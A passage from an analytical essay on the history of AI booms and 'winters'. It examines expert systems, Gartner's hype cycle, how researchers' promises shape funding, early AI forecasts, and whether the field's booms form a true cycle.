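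The length of the winter depends on the measure. Haigh describes a slump of two decades, which better fits attendance and printed mentions. Senator's shorter winter, from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, better fits the revival of research on methods that learn from data.

Titles of conference papers show that researchers lost interest in expert systems before users did. From 1989 the American association held a separate conference for AI programs that organisations had put into use. By Senator's counts, 24% of the papers there had "expert" in their titles in the first four years and 22% in the next four, while the number of papers fell by about a quarter. At the association's main research conference, expert systems disappeared from the titles.

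### Work that continued through the winter

University teaching changed little. In the early 1990s, students at Manchester could specialise in AI, which had four dedicated lecturers, several colleagues in related fields, and a group of postdoctoral researchers and funded doctoral students. Some places outside the United States and Britain may have had no winter. South Korean funding and publications kept rising, and Liebowitz (1997), in *Worldwide Perspectives and Trends in Expert Systems*, counts nearly 800 papers from about 50 countries at three world congresses on expert systems in the 1990s.

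Research also produced better ways of handling uncertainty. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions but calculated it by arbitrary rules. Pearl's Bayesian networks instead represent which causes lead to which effects, and use the laws of probability to update every estimate when new evidence arrives.

Suppose a computer fails to start if its power supply or its memory is faulty, and for no other reason. Each fault independently has a 10% chance of being present. The chance that the computer fails is then 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If it does fail, the chance that the power supply is faulty is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If a technician then finds that the memory is faulty, that fully explains the failure, so the chance of a faulty power supply drops back to 10%.

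An if-then rule that infers a faulty power supply from the failure with 53% confidence would give the same answer before and after the technician's discovery. A knowledge engineer could add an exception, but a realistic problem would need exceptions for a huge number of combinations. A Bayesian network makes the correction automatically. The AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote that within a few years leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps had adopted the probabilistic approach.

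Other research from the winter led to consumer products. By the end of the 1990s, former members of the speech-recognition groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon were selling dictation software that worked on home computers. iRobot, which MIT researcher Rodney Brooks founded with his students, had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s.

Rule-based software survived too, in business systems and in network security, where automated rules became central. A few of the old companies did better in the winter than in the boom. Carnegie Group had never made a profit by 1989, but under a new president who concentrated on sales, it was then profitable for eight quarters in a row. It raised $11.1 million on the stock market in 1995. Gensym, formed by staff who left Lisp Machines Inc. in 1986, sold expert systems for controlling industrial processes. It went public in 1996, and three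 years later it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million.

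## The Gartner hype cycle and how promises shape funding

Expert systems rose quickly, collapsed and then survived in narrower uses. In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, drew a curve showing much the same path for new technologies in general, which she called the hype cycle. People in business now use it widely, often to argue that a technology in trouble will recover.

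The standard hype cycle happens once and ends on a plateau, so it is not strictly a cycle. In it, inflated expectations are supposed to cause the disappointment that follows, and this causal link matters for AI winters.

### Five stages and two curves

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe what happens at each stage. These are the stages under the names that Gartner uses today:

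1. Innovation trigger: a breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release attracts publicity. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: journalists discuss how the technology might change the world, start-ups multiply, and a few adventurous companies try expensive early products.
3. Trough of disillusionment: some trials fail publicly, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or go out of business.
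4. Slope of enlightenment: suppliers bring out second- and third-generation products, and customers learn what the technology is good for. When this stage begins, often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted it.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream customers start buying. This typically begins when about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology.

Howard Fosdick had already published a graph in *Enterprise Systems Journal* in 1992 showing that publicity for a technology peaked well before the technology became useful to a company's computing department. He wanted to help readers tell which technologies would last, and he did not assume that a technology would recover after the publicity faded.

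Fenn's curve joins two others. One is bell-shaped and represents excitement, which rises and falls. The other is S-shaped and represents performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Year | Publicity | Usefulness | Total | Total if the technology never works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 100 |
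| 3 | 40 | 3 | 43 | 40 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 49 | 49 | 0 |

The total has Gartner's shape, with a trough in year 5. But usefulness doubled between years 4 and 5, so the trough came entirely from fading publicity. The last column has the same publicity and no usefulness, and for the first four years the two totals are almost the same. Someone whose technology has just entered the trough therefore cannot use Gartner's curve to argue that it will recover, because the recovery comes from the S-shaped curve of usefulness, which the technology may not have.

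It is also unclear what the total measures. The 2003 version of the chart labels its vertical axis "visibility", while later versions use "expectations". Researchers can count newspaper articles and measure error rates, but they have no common unit for adding the two.

### How analysts place a technology on the curve

According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Gartner's analysts consider stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries, then argue until they agree on a technology's position. They do not use a formula to calculate it. One analyst estimated that 50 or 60 people might debate the positions on a single chart, each responsible for a few of them.

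Linden and Fenn write that hype mostly determines a technology's position early on, and that evidence of maturity and adoption matters more later. A dot's move to the right along the curve can therefore partly reflect a change in what the analysts look at. A technology can also have several positions at once. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. The heights of different technologies are not comparable because each has its own scale.

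Analysts have described a rule that a technology's dot never moves backwards on the chart, because moving it back would mean admitting a mistake. Instead, they wait for the market to catch up. They have not always followed this rule. On Gartner's chart for AI, two technologies that had advanced in 2023 moved back in 2024. Under another rule, analysts remove technologies after three years to make room for new ones. Both rules make the charts poor evidence for the curve, since a dot that can only move forward will seem to progress, and a technology that was removed may have failed or succeeded.

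Fenn defends the curve as a description of something that happens whether or not anyone charts it. Its stated purpose is to help companies decide when to buy a technology. A company that tolerates risk might adopt early, while a cautious one should usually wait. Linden and Fenn warn against buying a technology because it is fashionable or ignoring it because it has gone out of fashion, which is sensible advice even if few technologies follow the full curve. They also concede that other methods work better for ranking technologies against each other.

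The chart may affect where money goes. One of Gartner's analysts recalled large American banks that planned their innovation budgets around it, and another said that suppliers sometimes change their plans to match it. If enough customers delay buying a technology because it is supposedly heading for the trough, their delays help cause its decline.

### Do technologies follow the curve?

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases, where one might expect to find them most easily, but found mismatches between the records and the model. They still thought hype was worth studying, and suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

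The investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of Gartner's annual charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of his conclusions, lists several ways technologies left the expected path. Many died. Others progressed while nobody was paying attention, and some major ones went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream. The smartphone, for example, first appeared on the charts in 2006, already past the peak and on the slope of enlightenment.

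Mullany concluded that the typical technology does not follow the curve, and that people think it does because they remember successes better than failures. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence. For example, suppose that out of 100 technologies, 20 follow the full path, another 20 reach wide use without a trough, and the other 60 fail. Someone who remembered only the 40 successes would think that half of all technologies follow the curve.

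The same estimate is little help in judging whether a technology already in the trough will recover, because the odds depend on how many of the 100 fell into one. If 50 did, 20 recoveries would be a rate of 40%, but if 80 did, the rate would be only 25%.

Linden and Fenn allow for many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. Some technologies become features of other products, some become extinct, and "ghosts" work but attract too few customers. In 2003 they listed video on demand as a ghost but said that ghosts might return. Streaming has since made it an ordinary way to watch television. They wrote that a technology could take from two years to two decades to complete the curve, and Fenn's colleague Mark Raskino later told The Irish Times that it could take thirty years. Because the model allows so many outcomes over such a wide range of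 times, hardly any technology's history could prove it wrong.

### Where Gartner placed AI

Linden and Fenn put AI among the "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly go through cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment. They thought such technologies usually develop very slowly because of basic difficulties with their methods, and that a terrorist attack or even a prominent article could revive interest. This pattern fits the claim of recurring booms and busts in interest much better than the standard curve does, but it lacks the plateau that distinguishes Gartner's curve from an ordinary boom-and-bust series.

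*21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) applied the standard curve to the whole field. In Menzies's account, early successes with expert systems led to unrealistic expectations, a rush of start-ups and soaring conference attendance, and then the field fell into a trough. Two publications from 2003 thus used the same model to describe AI's history, one as a single hype cycle and the other as a series.

Gartner's placements of particular kinds of AI are easier to compare with later events. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that Gartner had put machine learning at the peak of the hype cycle in August 2016. The transformer appeared in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020, and corporate investment in AI was still rising in 2021, so anyone who had treated the peak as a signal to leave would have missed most of the boom.

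Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, writes that generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content, first appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report in 2020, two years before publicists began filling her inbox with the phrase. By August 2023 Gartner had placed the technology at the peak of the hype cycle for sales software. Smithers (2023), in *the AI bubble, again*, shared this news with a mailing list but said he trusts marketing insights about as much as horoscopes.

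In 2025 Gartner moved generative AI into the trough of disillusionment on its chart for AI and put AI agents at the peak. Yet corporate investment in AI nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Investment is a measure of expectations, so investors at least were not disillusioned. A single curve cannot represent both investors and Gartner's clients, which are mostly companies that buy technology. Those companies may well have been disappointed by their first projects while investors were still paying for more chips.

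### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists who study expectations have a more useful account of how hype affects research. They treat a promise as something that changes what people do, whether or not it comes true. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) contrasts this with the approach of consultants, who use hype to judge how far a technology has developed so that clients can decide when to invest. The sociologists study the "performative" force of expectations, meaning their power to help create the future that people expect.

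In 1993 Harro van Lente described the main mechanism by which promises shape funding as a cycle of promises and requirements. Researchers make a broad promise, such as a machine that understands speech. The promise attracts money and allies that a vaguer programme would not have attracted. To justify the money, somebody has to turn the promise into specific goals with dates, which the researchers must then meet. If they miss the goals, people doubt both the project and the broad promise behind it.

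DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative followed these steps. The agency promised Congress military applications, and its planners made a self-driving vehicle one of the goals. When the vehicle failed, it discredited other work too. Without the promise, the program might have received less money, but it would also have had fewer goals to miss.

A promise can also help make itself true. If investors believe that larger models will be better, developers can buy the chips to build them, and the models may then improve. The mechanism therefore does not imply that every boom ends in a bust. It explains how disappointment spreads from one project to a whole field, but predicting a winter also requires knowing whether researchers can do what they promised.

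The MIT researcher Patrick Winston described how a shortage of money can start the process. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article in which Winston recalled that when funding was scarce, AI researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that the new fashion for AI would lead to another disappointment. If he was right, this would be a cycle in the strict sense, because scarcity leads to exaggeration, which attracts money, which leads to missed obligations and then to scarcity again.

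It also helps explain why researchers might exaggerate even if they all know it will harm the field. Suppose there are 100 laboratories. A laboratory that exaggerates wins an extra $5 million, but it makes the eventual disappointment worse and costs every laboratory, including itself, $100,000 in later funding. Exaggerating leaves that laboratory $4.9 million better off and costs the field $10 million. If all 100 do it, each gains $5 million and loses $10 million. These figures are invented, but Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, makes a similar point about researchers who talk to journalists. The field would lose little by setting realistic expectations, but one careful researcher is unlikely to change what the public thinks.

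The historical evidence for this version of the cycle is mixed. According to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, which Muehlhauser cites, researchers became more careful during the 1970s as they realised how far behind schedule they were. When funding returned in the 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues against overclaiming, as they did at the 1984 panel. So disappointment seems to have made at least some researchers more modest, the opposite of what one would expect from Winston's account.

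### Herbert Simon's forecast in context

Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast is probably the best-known broken promise in AI. In its most quoted form, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In another version from the same year, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, he added that the brain's abilities to solve problems and handle information would be duplicated within a decade. Simon expected machines to replace professionals, leaving more people to drive elephants and push wheelbarrows.

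Muehlhauser, who reviewed old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that people exaggerate what Simon meant. In the original passage, Simon added that comparative advantage would leave people with many jobs, including some manual work, operating machinery such as earth movers, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting machines with general human-level intelligence.

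Comparative advantage means that a worker should do the job for which they give up least. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 60 invoices or make 3 repairs, while a person can process 6 invoices or make 2 repairs. The machine is better at both. But in the time each takes to make one repair, the machine could process 20 invoices and the person only 3, so if machines are scarce, they should process the invoices and the person should make the repairs.

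This example is a problem for Muehlhauser's reading. People can have a comparative advantage in repairs even when machines are better at everything, so Simon's remarks about jobs do not imply that he saw limits on what machines would be able to do. His employment forecast is milder in context, but his technical forecast was about as bold as its reputation suggests.

### How typical Simon was

Simon had forecast in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Several other prominent researchers were as optimistic as Simon. Marvin Minsky, for example, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

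In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, within a factor of 1.5. This gave a range of about 13 to 30 years and a central date of 1979. By 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. The two forecasts describe slightly different machines, but the central date became 15 years later over the 11 years between them.

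The most extreme forecast is also the least reliably reported. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article, about the robot Shakey, misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team had shown the reporter nothing because it was changing computers at the time, and that the reporter described things he had never seen.

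Others were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He thought people and computers would work together in the meantime, which might last 10 years or 500. Muehlhauser also notes that the vast majority of early AI publications did not forecast when general intelligence would arrive, so the quotable predictions may come from an unusually confident minority.

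The earliest survey he found dates from 1972. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human:

| Expected wait | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Simon's forecast of twenty years would have put him in roughly the most optimistic quarter of those asked in 1972. The comparison is a little unfair, because by then the field had had twelve more years to become disappointed, and nobody seems to have asked the same question in 1960. But it shows that a year before the Lighthill report, much of the field was not promising human-level AI soon.

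Muehlhauser's larger collection of 65 published forecasts is less informative about the field. Only five come from the earliest AI scientists, while 41 come from either futurists who knew one another in the 1990s or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Only three date from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from growing computer power. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that would make money on narrow tasks, rather than machines as intelligent as people.

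### Whether hype caused the winters

The argument that hype causes winters holds only if leading researchers promised much more than they could deliver. Funders must also have paid because of those promises, stopped because the promises failed, and been unlikely to stop otherwise.

There is good evidence that leading researchers overpromised in the 1960s, even if many of their colleagues did not. In the 1980s the claims were narrower, and many of the worst forecasts were about market size. Some of the press was sceptical. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but it was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

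It is less clear that funders paid because of the promises. Haigh writes that military agencies supplied about 80% of US federal research and development money in the 1950s and paid for most early computing projects of any kind. AI's share was small by comparison. He is inclined to see the field's founders as clever people who diverted a little of the abundant Cold War money to their own obsessions. If so, they might have got much of their funding with more modest claims. Many companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s were responding to the success of XCON.

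Disappointment was one reason for the cuts but rarely the only one. Lighthill complained that no part of the field had produced the major impact researchers had promised. But the American law on military research came out of the Vietnam War, and Lisp machines failed because ordinary computers became cheaper. The deadlines in Simon's forecasts do not match the winters well either. Those for chess and for duplicating the brain's problem-solving passed in 1967 and 1970, so a funder in 1973 could fairly have held them against him. But his twenty-year deadline passed in 1980, just as companies were beginning to invest heavily in AI, so that failed forecast evidently did not prevent a boom.

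The final premise, that without hype there would have been no winter, is the weakest. Haigh points out that people also made overly optimistic forecasts about computer graphics, scientific computing and databases, and that those fields eventually exceeded the forecasts. Hype can therefore occur without a winter, and a bust can occur without much hype, as in the 1960s glut of mathematicians that a speaker described at the 1984 panel.

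Haigh explains why AI was so exposed. The early field was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and produced little that anyone could sell, so it depended on persuading a handful of rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close. This suggests a better version of the argument, which is that hype is most dangerous for a field with few sponsors and no customers, because one disappointed official can cut much of its income.

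### Hendler's three conditions

The computer scientist James Hendler gave an explanation in which hype plays a smaller part. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008), he asked whether the field was heading for another winter and answered, "Not if we take action now." Wilson summarises the three conditions that Hendler thought had combined to cause the winter of the 1980s.

The American government cut funding for AI in the 1970s, but the effects took five to ten years to appear because projects it had already approved ran to completion. If an agency awards the same number of five-year grants every January and then stops, 80% of the usual number are still running in the first year without new awards, 60% in the second, and none by the fifth. Laboratories could therefore seem fairly healthy for a year or two after the funding decision that would eventually close them.

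The dates do not fit very well. George Heilmeier took over DARPA in 1975, and AI was booming five to ten years later, from 1980 to 1985. Even a ten-year delay would link the 1987 collapse only to a cut made in about 1977. Running down old grants would have caused a gradual decline, but the market fell suddenly. The National Research Council also found that the main laboratories had not lost much DARPA money.

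A more favourable reading is that the change in the 1970s reduced the supply of new ideas more than it reduced total spending. DARPA's computing office moved money from basic research to applications, and a company in 1985 could sell only what researchers had already invented. Minsky and Roger Schank complained in *Fortune* in 1984 that expert systems mostly used programming techniques that were twenty years old and had become practical because computers were cheaper. If so, the boom was using up old research faster than anyone was replacing it, which would link the decisions of the 1970s to the collapse in the 1980s.

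Hendler's second condition was that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems and moved to topics on which they had made less progress. The field therefore lost credit for a technology that was succeeding in industry. In their complaint, Minsky and Schank, two of the best-known people in AI, likewise told a business magazine that the field's most profitable product was old technology. Wilson thinks language researchers risk doing something similar today, and urges them to remind the public that their field contributed to early search engines, spam filters and software that made old printed texts searchable.

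The third condition was that the hardware needed for AI became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the balance of power in research. A laboratory with a rare, expensive machine loses its advantage when everyone can buy one. This fits the failure of Lisp machines, but it is harder to see why cheap computers would have reduced AI research overall, since they also let more people do it. Twenty years later, cheap graphics chips helped to start a boom. Wilson admits that judging whether any of the three conditions holds at a given time is partly subjective. Hendler's own warning came only four years before AlexNet.

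## Whether a few booms make a cycle

Even if hype caused one or two AI winters, that would not show that winters keep coming back. Judging whether they do requires a list of the booms and busts, and the published lists disagree about how many there were and when they happened.

### What the chronologies say

The most familiar list is in Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, which in its 2014 form gives two major winters, 1974–80 and 1987–93, and several smaller episodes. Church had reproduced the same list in 2011. Its nine entries run from the failure of machine translation in 1966 to the fading of Japan's Fifth Generation project in the 1990s. Five of them began before 1974 and none dates from between 1976 and 1986, so no entry shows that the first winter lasted until 1980.

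Another history, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues, 2018), gives the same years for the winters and calls the time since 2000 a third spring. It describes 1997 to 2000 as a period of progress "in the background" but assigns 1993 to 1997 to no season. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) gives different dates, placing the first cuts in the late 1960s and the start of the present boom in 2012.

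Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, combined 16 such histories into a single "temperature" chart. They took illustrations of AI's ups and downs from journal articles, blogs and presentations, and scaled each so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest was −10. The combined chart shows a winter from 1995 to 2010.

| History | First winter | Second winter | Present boom begins |
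|---|---|---|---|
| *AI winter* and Church | 1974–80 | 1987–93 | Not dated |
| Andreu Perez and colleagues | 1974–80 | 1987–93 | 2000 |
| Toosi and colleagues | Cuts from the late 1960s, winter until the 1980s | Until the mid-1990s | 2012 |
| Pitkäranta and Hyvönen | The 1970s | Includes 1995–2010 | After 2010 |
| Haigh in Communications of the ACM | No general winter | Attendance falls from 1986 to about 1999 | 2012 |

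The years from 2000 to 2010 appear as spring in one row and winter in another, and that decade is longer than either winter on the standard list.

The temperature scale cannot show whether AI's booms form a cycle, because it measures how people draw the history of AI. Every chart has to reach both +10 and −10, so its lowest point scores −10 whether it shows a mild dip or a total collapse. The 16 charts are also not independent, because the collection includes both a chart by Noguchi and colleagues and the one Toosi and colleagues adapted from it.

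### Chauvet's thirty-year cycle

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) proposes the most definite period, with peaks around 1958, 1988 and 2018. At each peak, researchers produce impressive programs and make large claims for them. Philosophers and psychologists object, unexpected difficulties appear, and a winter generally follows. Chauvet takes this pattern from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who described it in the 1960s.

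Some of the arguments come back. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that neural networks could not explain how people build thoughts out of parts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but nothing in the design of a network guarantees this. Thirty years later the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, including that it had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure.

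The dates are less convincing. Chauvet lists Dreyfus's 1965 critique and Minsky and Papert's 1969 book under 1958, but they appeared 23 and 19 years before 1988, not 30. The peaks also have no consistent relation to the winters. On the standard dates, the first winter began 16 years after the first peak, and the second began a year before the second peak. The years after the third peak brought ChatGPT and record investment.

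Chauvet's proposed mechanism is that some researchers keep working through each winter and make quiet theoretical advances, which combine with faster computers to produce the next successes. These advances could be part of a true cycle only if the winter helped cause them. The faster computers could not be part of one, and Chauvet himself calls their progress "definitely non-cyclic".

### The wave that the histories leave out

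None of the 16 histories mentions the Semantic Web. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, proposed it in 2001 with Ora Lassila and James Hendler. Hendler later asked whether another AI winter was coming. A person can read on a clinic's web page that it opens at nine, but a simple program can't pick that time out of the text. On the Semantic Web, the clinic would label its opening time using a shared vocabulary, so that a program could find it and compare it with someone's calendar. Software agents, programs that act for a user, would then arrange meetings and make purchases.

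This was symbolic AI, though it wasn't called that, since it depended on explicit facts and rules of logic. It also attracted much research in years that most chronologies call a winter. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen counted Google Scholar results for the phrase "software agents" and found 463 for 1990–94, 15,700 for 2000–04 and 16,700 for 2005–09.

Ten years later the count had fallen by only 8%, to 15,400. Over the same decade, the phrase's frequency in Google's collection of books fell by half. Researchers apparently kept writing about agents while book authors wrote about them less, though a count of papers and a share of words are not strictly comparable.

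Google Scholar's counts are also rough. A search for "software agent" without quotation marks found about 413,000 results for 2010, about 80 times as many as the exact phrase "software agents" found in its peak year. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen call their figures indicative, and Hyvönen works on the Semantic Web and so has a reason to want people to remember it. Still, even the exact-phrase count shows a large wave.

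Lassila has suggested that the Semantic Web was omitted partly because AI had such a bad reputation that researchers avoided the term. The ACM's classification of computer science likewise puts the Semantic Web under information systems. A history that covers only work people called AI will therefore leave it out.

Agents also went through a boom and a disappointment. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that an information-based company that did not invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a co-author wrote that expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that agents would take over the logic of business software.

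### One clear boom and bust

Interest in AI probably did not collapse across the field in the 1970s, when SIGART's membership was growing fast. If it didn't, the field as a whole had only one clear boom and bust before the present boom. Companies began to invest heavily in about 1980, and the present boom began in 2012, so there is only one interval between the starts of booms, of about 32 years.

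The average gap between booms is hard to estimate from a single gap. If booms start at random, with the same chance every year, one gap of 32 years is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true average anywhere from about 9 years to more than 1,200. American business cycles show the same problem, since an economist who knew of only one might have seen the 17-month cycle or the 101-month one.

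The apparent length of a cycle also depends on which booms are counted. The expert-systems boom peaked in about 1986. If the present boom peaked in 2025, which nobody can know yet, the gap between peaks is 39 years. If the Semantic Web counts as an AI boom that peaked in about 2005, there are two gaps of about 20 years instead. Someone looking for either a 20-year or a 40-year cycle could therefore find one.

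### How averaging turns chance into waves

Even a long series of booms and busts might not be a cycle, because averaging can turn unrelated events into waves. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutzky gave the classic demonstration in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (1937). He took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and added up the first ten, then the second to the eleventh, and so on. He plotted a stretch of these sums next to an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves looked very similar.

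The waves appear because each sum of ten digits shares nine of them with the next. A high sum therefore usually has high neighbours. In general, if an average covers *n* independent yearly shocks, the correlation between one year's average and the next is 1 − 1/*n*. Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, calls this the Slutsky–Yule effect because the British statistician Udny Yule independently discovered something similar.

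A formula that Stephen Rice found in the 1940s gives the average length of the waves. According to Nyberg, Lizana and Ambjörnsson (2017), in *Zero-Crossing Statistics for Non-Markovian Time Series*, a series of normally distributed values with correlation *ρ* between neighbours crosses its long-run average arccos(*ρ*)/*π* times per step. Half of those crossings are upward. The mean time between upward crossings is therefore

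2*π* / arccos(1 − 1/*n*).

| Years averaged | Correlation between neighbouring years | Mean years between upward crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 46 | 0.98 | 30 |

These are averages, and individual gaps vary a lot. Some crossings are small wobbles around the average, so the waves an observer would notice are longer than the table suggests.

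In research, slow turnover causes the averaging. Grants run for several years, a doctorate can take five or six, and a professor may stay for decades. Suppose everyone who enters AI stays for exactly ten years, and the number entering each year depends on unrelated events, such as a war, a hostile report or a striking demonstration. The size of the field is then the sum of the last ten intakes, which is Slutzky's calculation. It would rise above its average about every 14 years, or about every 20 years if people stayed for 20.

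In this model, a bust follows a boom because the people from a good intake leave after ten years and an ordinary intake replaces them. The boom itself does not cause the bust. An observer would see booms and busts and could easily invent a story in which broken promises caused the busts.

A single average would have to cover 46 years, longer than most careers, to produce a mean gap of 30 years. But Slutzky also pointed out that consequences become causes, and he averaged some of his series twice. For example, the number of AI researchers might depend on the last eight years of intakes, and the public's impression of AI might depend on the last eight years of research. Averaging twice over eight years produces a mean gap of about 29 years, close to Chauvet's figure.

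An analyst can also create waves by smoothing the data. Barnett separates a "real" reading of Slutzky, in which the economy adds up shocks, from a "statistical" one, in which the analyst does. Even if yearly mentions of a phrase in books were pure noise, the Ngram Viewer's seven-year smoothing would produce waves of about 12 years.

None of this proves that AI's booms came from chance. Barnett likewise notes that Slutzky showed random causes could produce business cycles, not that they did. In 1929, the economist Simon Kuznets concluded from Slutzky's result that if a chance event has lasting effects, economists should study the institutions that let its influence persist. For AI, those would include multi-year grants and long doctorates, whatever started a particular boom.

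### Many waves under one name

AI may not have a single history of booms and busts. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe the field as a changing collection of techniques, each with its own rise and fall. On this view, most chronologies follow whichever technique is most prominent at the time. Wikipedia's list fits this view well, since its entries concern translation, neural networks, speech recognition, Lisp machines and expert systems, which had their troubles at different times.

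Neural networks are the best example. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop listed "neuron nets" among its topics, and Frank Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as the men now remembered as AI's founders. By the 1980s the subject had vanished from AI textbooks. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition always had a largely separate research community, much of it in engineering schools. Work on neural networks could therefore continue after textbook authors removed them from AI.

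Interest in neural networks revived while most of AI was in decline. In 1988, as expert-systems companies were failing, the researcher Paul Smolensky wrote that the neural-network approach had grown in about five years from "an obscure cult" into a vigorous movement. In 1994, deep in the AI winter, the head of the AI group at Manchester called most of the field "thrashing around" but named neural networks as the most recent of perhaps three "islands of success". Haigh writes that computer scientists of the late 1970s saw neural networks as old and discredited, but that twenty years later the networks seemed new and exciting.

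This excitement faded too. Neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, and their specialists had little to do with the AI community. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning researchers to join its programme committee, but few were interested. Yet neural networks were already succeeding in industry. In 2009, Hinton and two students took only months to match a speech-transcription system that Microsoft had worked on for more than ten years.

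Interest in neural networks rose in the late 1950s, fell around 1970, rose again from the mid-1980s, declined after the mid-1990s and rose sharply after 2012. Only the first and last rises coincided with a general boom that continued for years.

But the waves cannot be completely independent. Suppose ten techniques attract equal interest, and interest in each typically swings 50% above or below its average. If they all move independently, total interest typically swings by only about 16%, because most of the rises and falls cancel. The collapse after 1986 was much larger than that. Either one technique made up most of the field's commercial interest, as expert systems did, or the techniques were affected by a shared cause. One shared cause was a bad reputation, which made Semantic Web researchers avoid the name AI even though they had not built the failed expert systems.

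### Evidence that would favour a cycle

If chance shocks and slow turnover produced the booms, a boom should not help predict interest after the people and grants have turned over. With ten-year averaging, the correlation between two years falls to 0.5 when they are five years apart and to zero when they are ten or more years apart. A thirty-year cycle would produce a negative correlation at about 15 years, so unusually high interest would tend to be followed by unusually low interest about 15 years later. Barnett adds that random waves can look regular for a while but, unlike a periodic series, then lose their rhythm.

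Researchers would need dozens of episodes for either test. They could get more by treating each technique in each country as a separate episode, such as expert systems in Japan or neural networks in Canada, and using yearly figures for people and money instead of drawings. These episodes would still provide less evidence than independent ones, because news and funding cross borders.

With so few booms, looking for the causal links directly may be more productive. The link from bust to boom most needs evidence, and the case of neural networks supplies little. The *Nature* article on backpropagation appeared at the height of the expert-systems boom, so that work did not require a winter. Hinton soon moved to Toronto, which helped make Canada a centre of deep learning. Haigh writes that he moved partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defence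 programme. Records showing that researchers or funders turned to neural networks because expert systems had failed would be better evidence for a cycle.

The link from boom to bust is easier to test, at least for the supply of researchers. If a boom draws in more students than the job market can later absorb, the surplus should appear sooner in countries where doctorates are shorter. British doctorates usually take less time than American ones, so if a boom began in both countries at once, Britain should have too many graduates first. A shock that hit both countries at the same time would not produce this lag between them.

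## The boom since 2012 and the market falls of 2026

If interest in AI is strictly cyclical, the boom that began in 2012 should eventually cause its own bust. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 could be the start of one. But share prices, revenue, capability and research activity did not move together that autumn, so they should be considered separately.

### What repeats and what differs

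In Communications of the ACM, Haigh finds that the AI of this century has several things in common with the AI of the 1970s to 1990s. People still hype it enormously, it still needs the fastest computers available, and the name still covers an arbitrary collection of techniques with only a loose connection to human thought.

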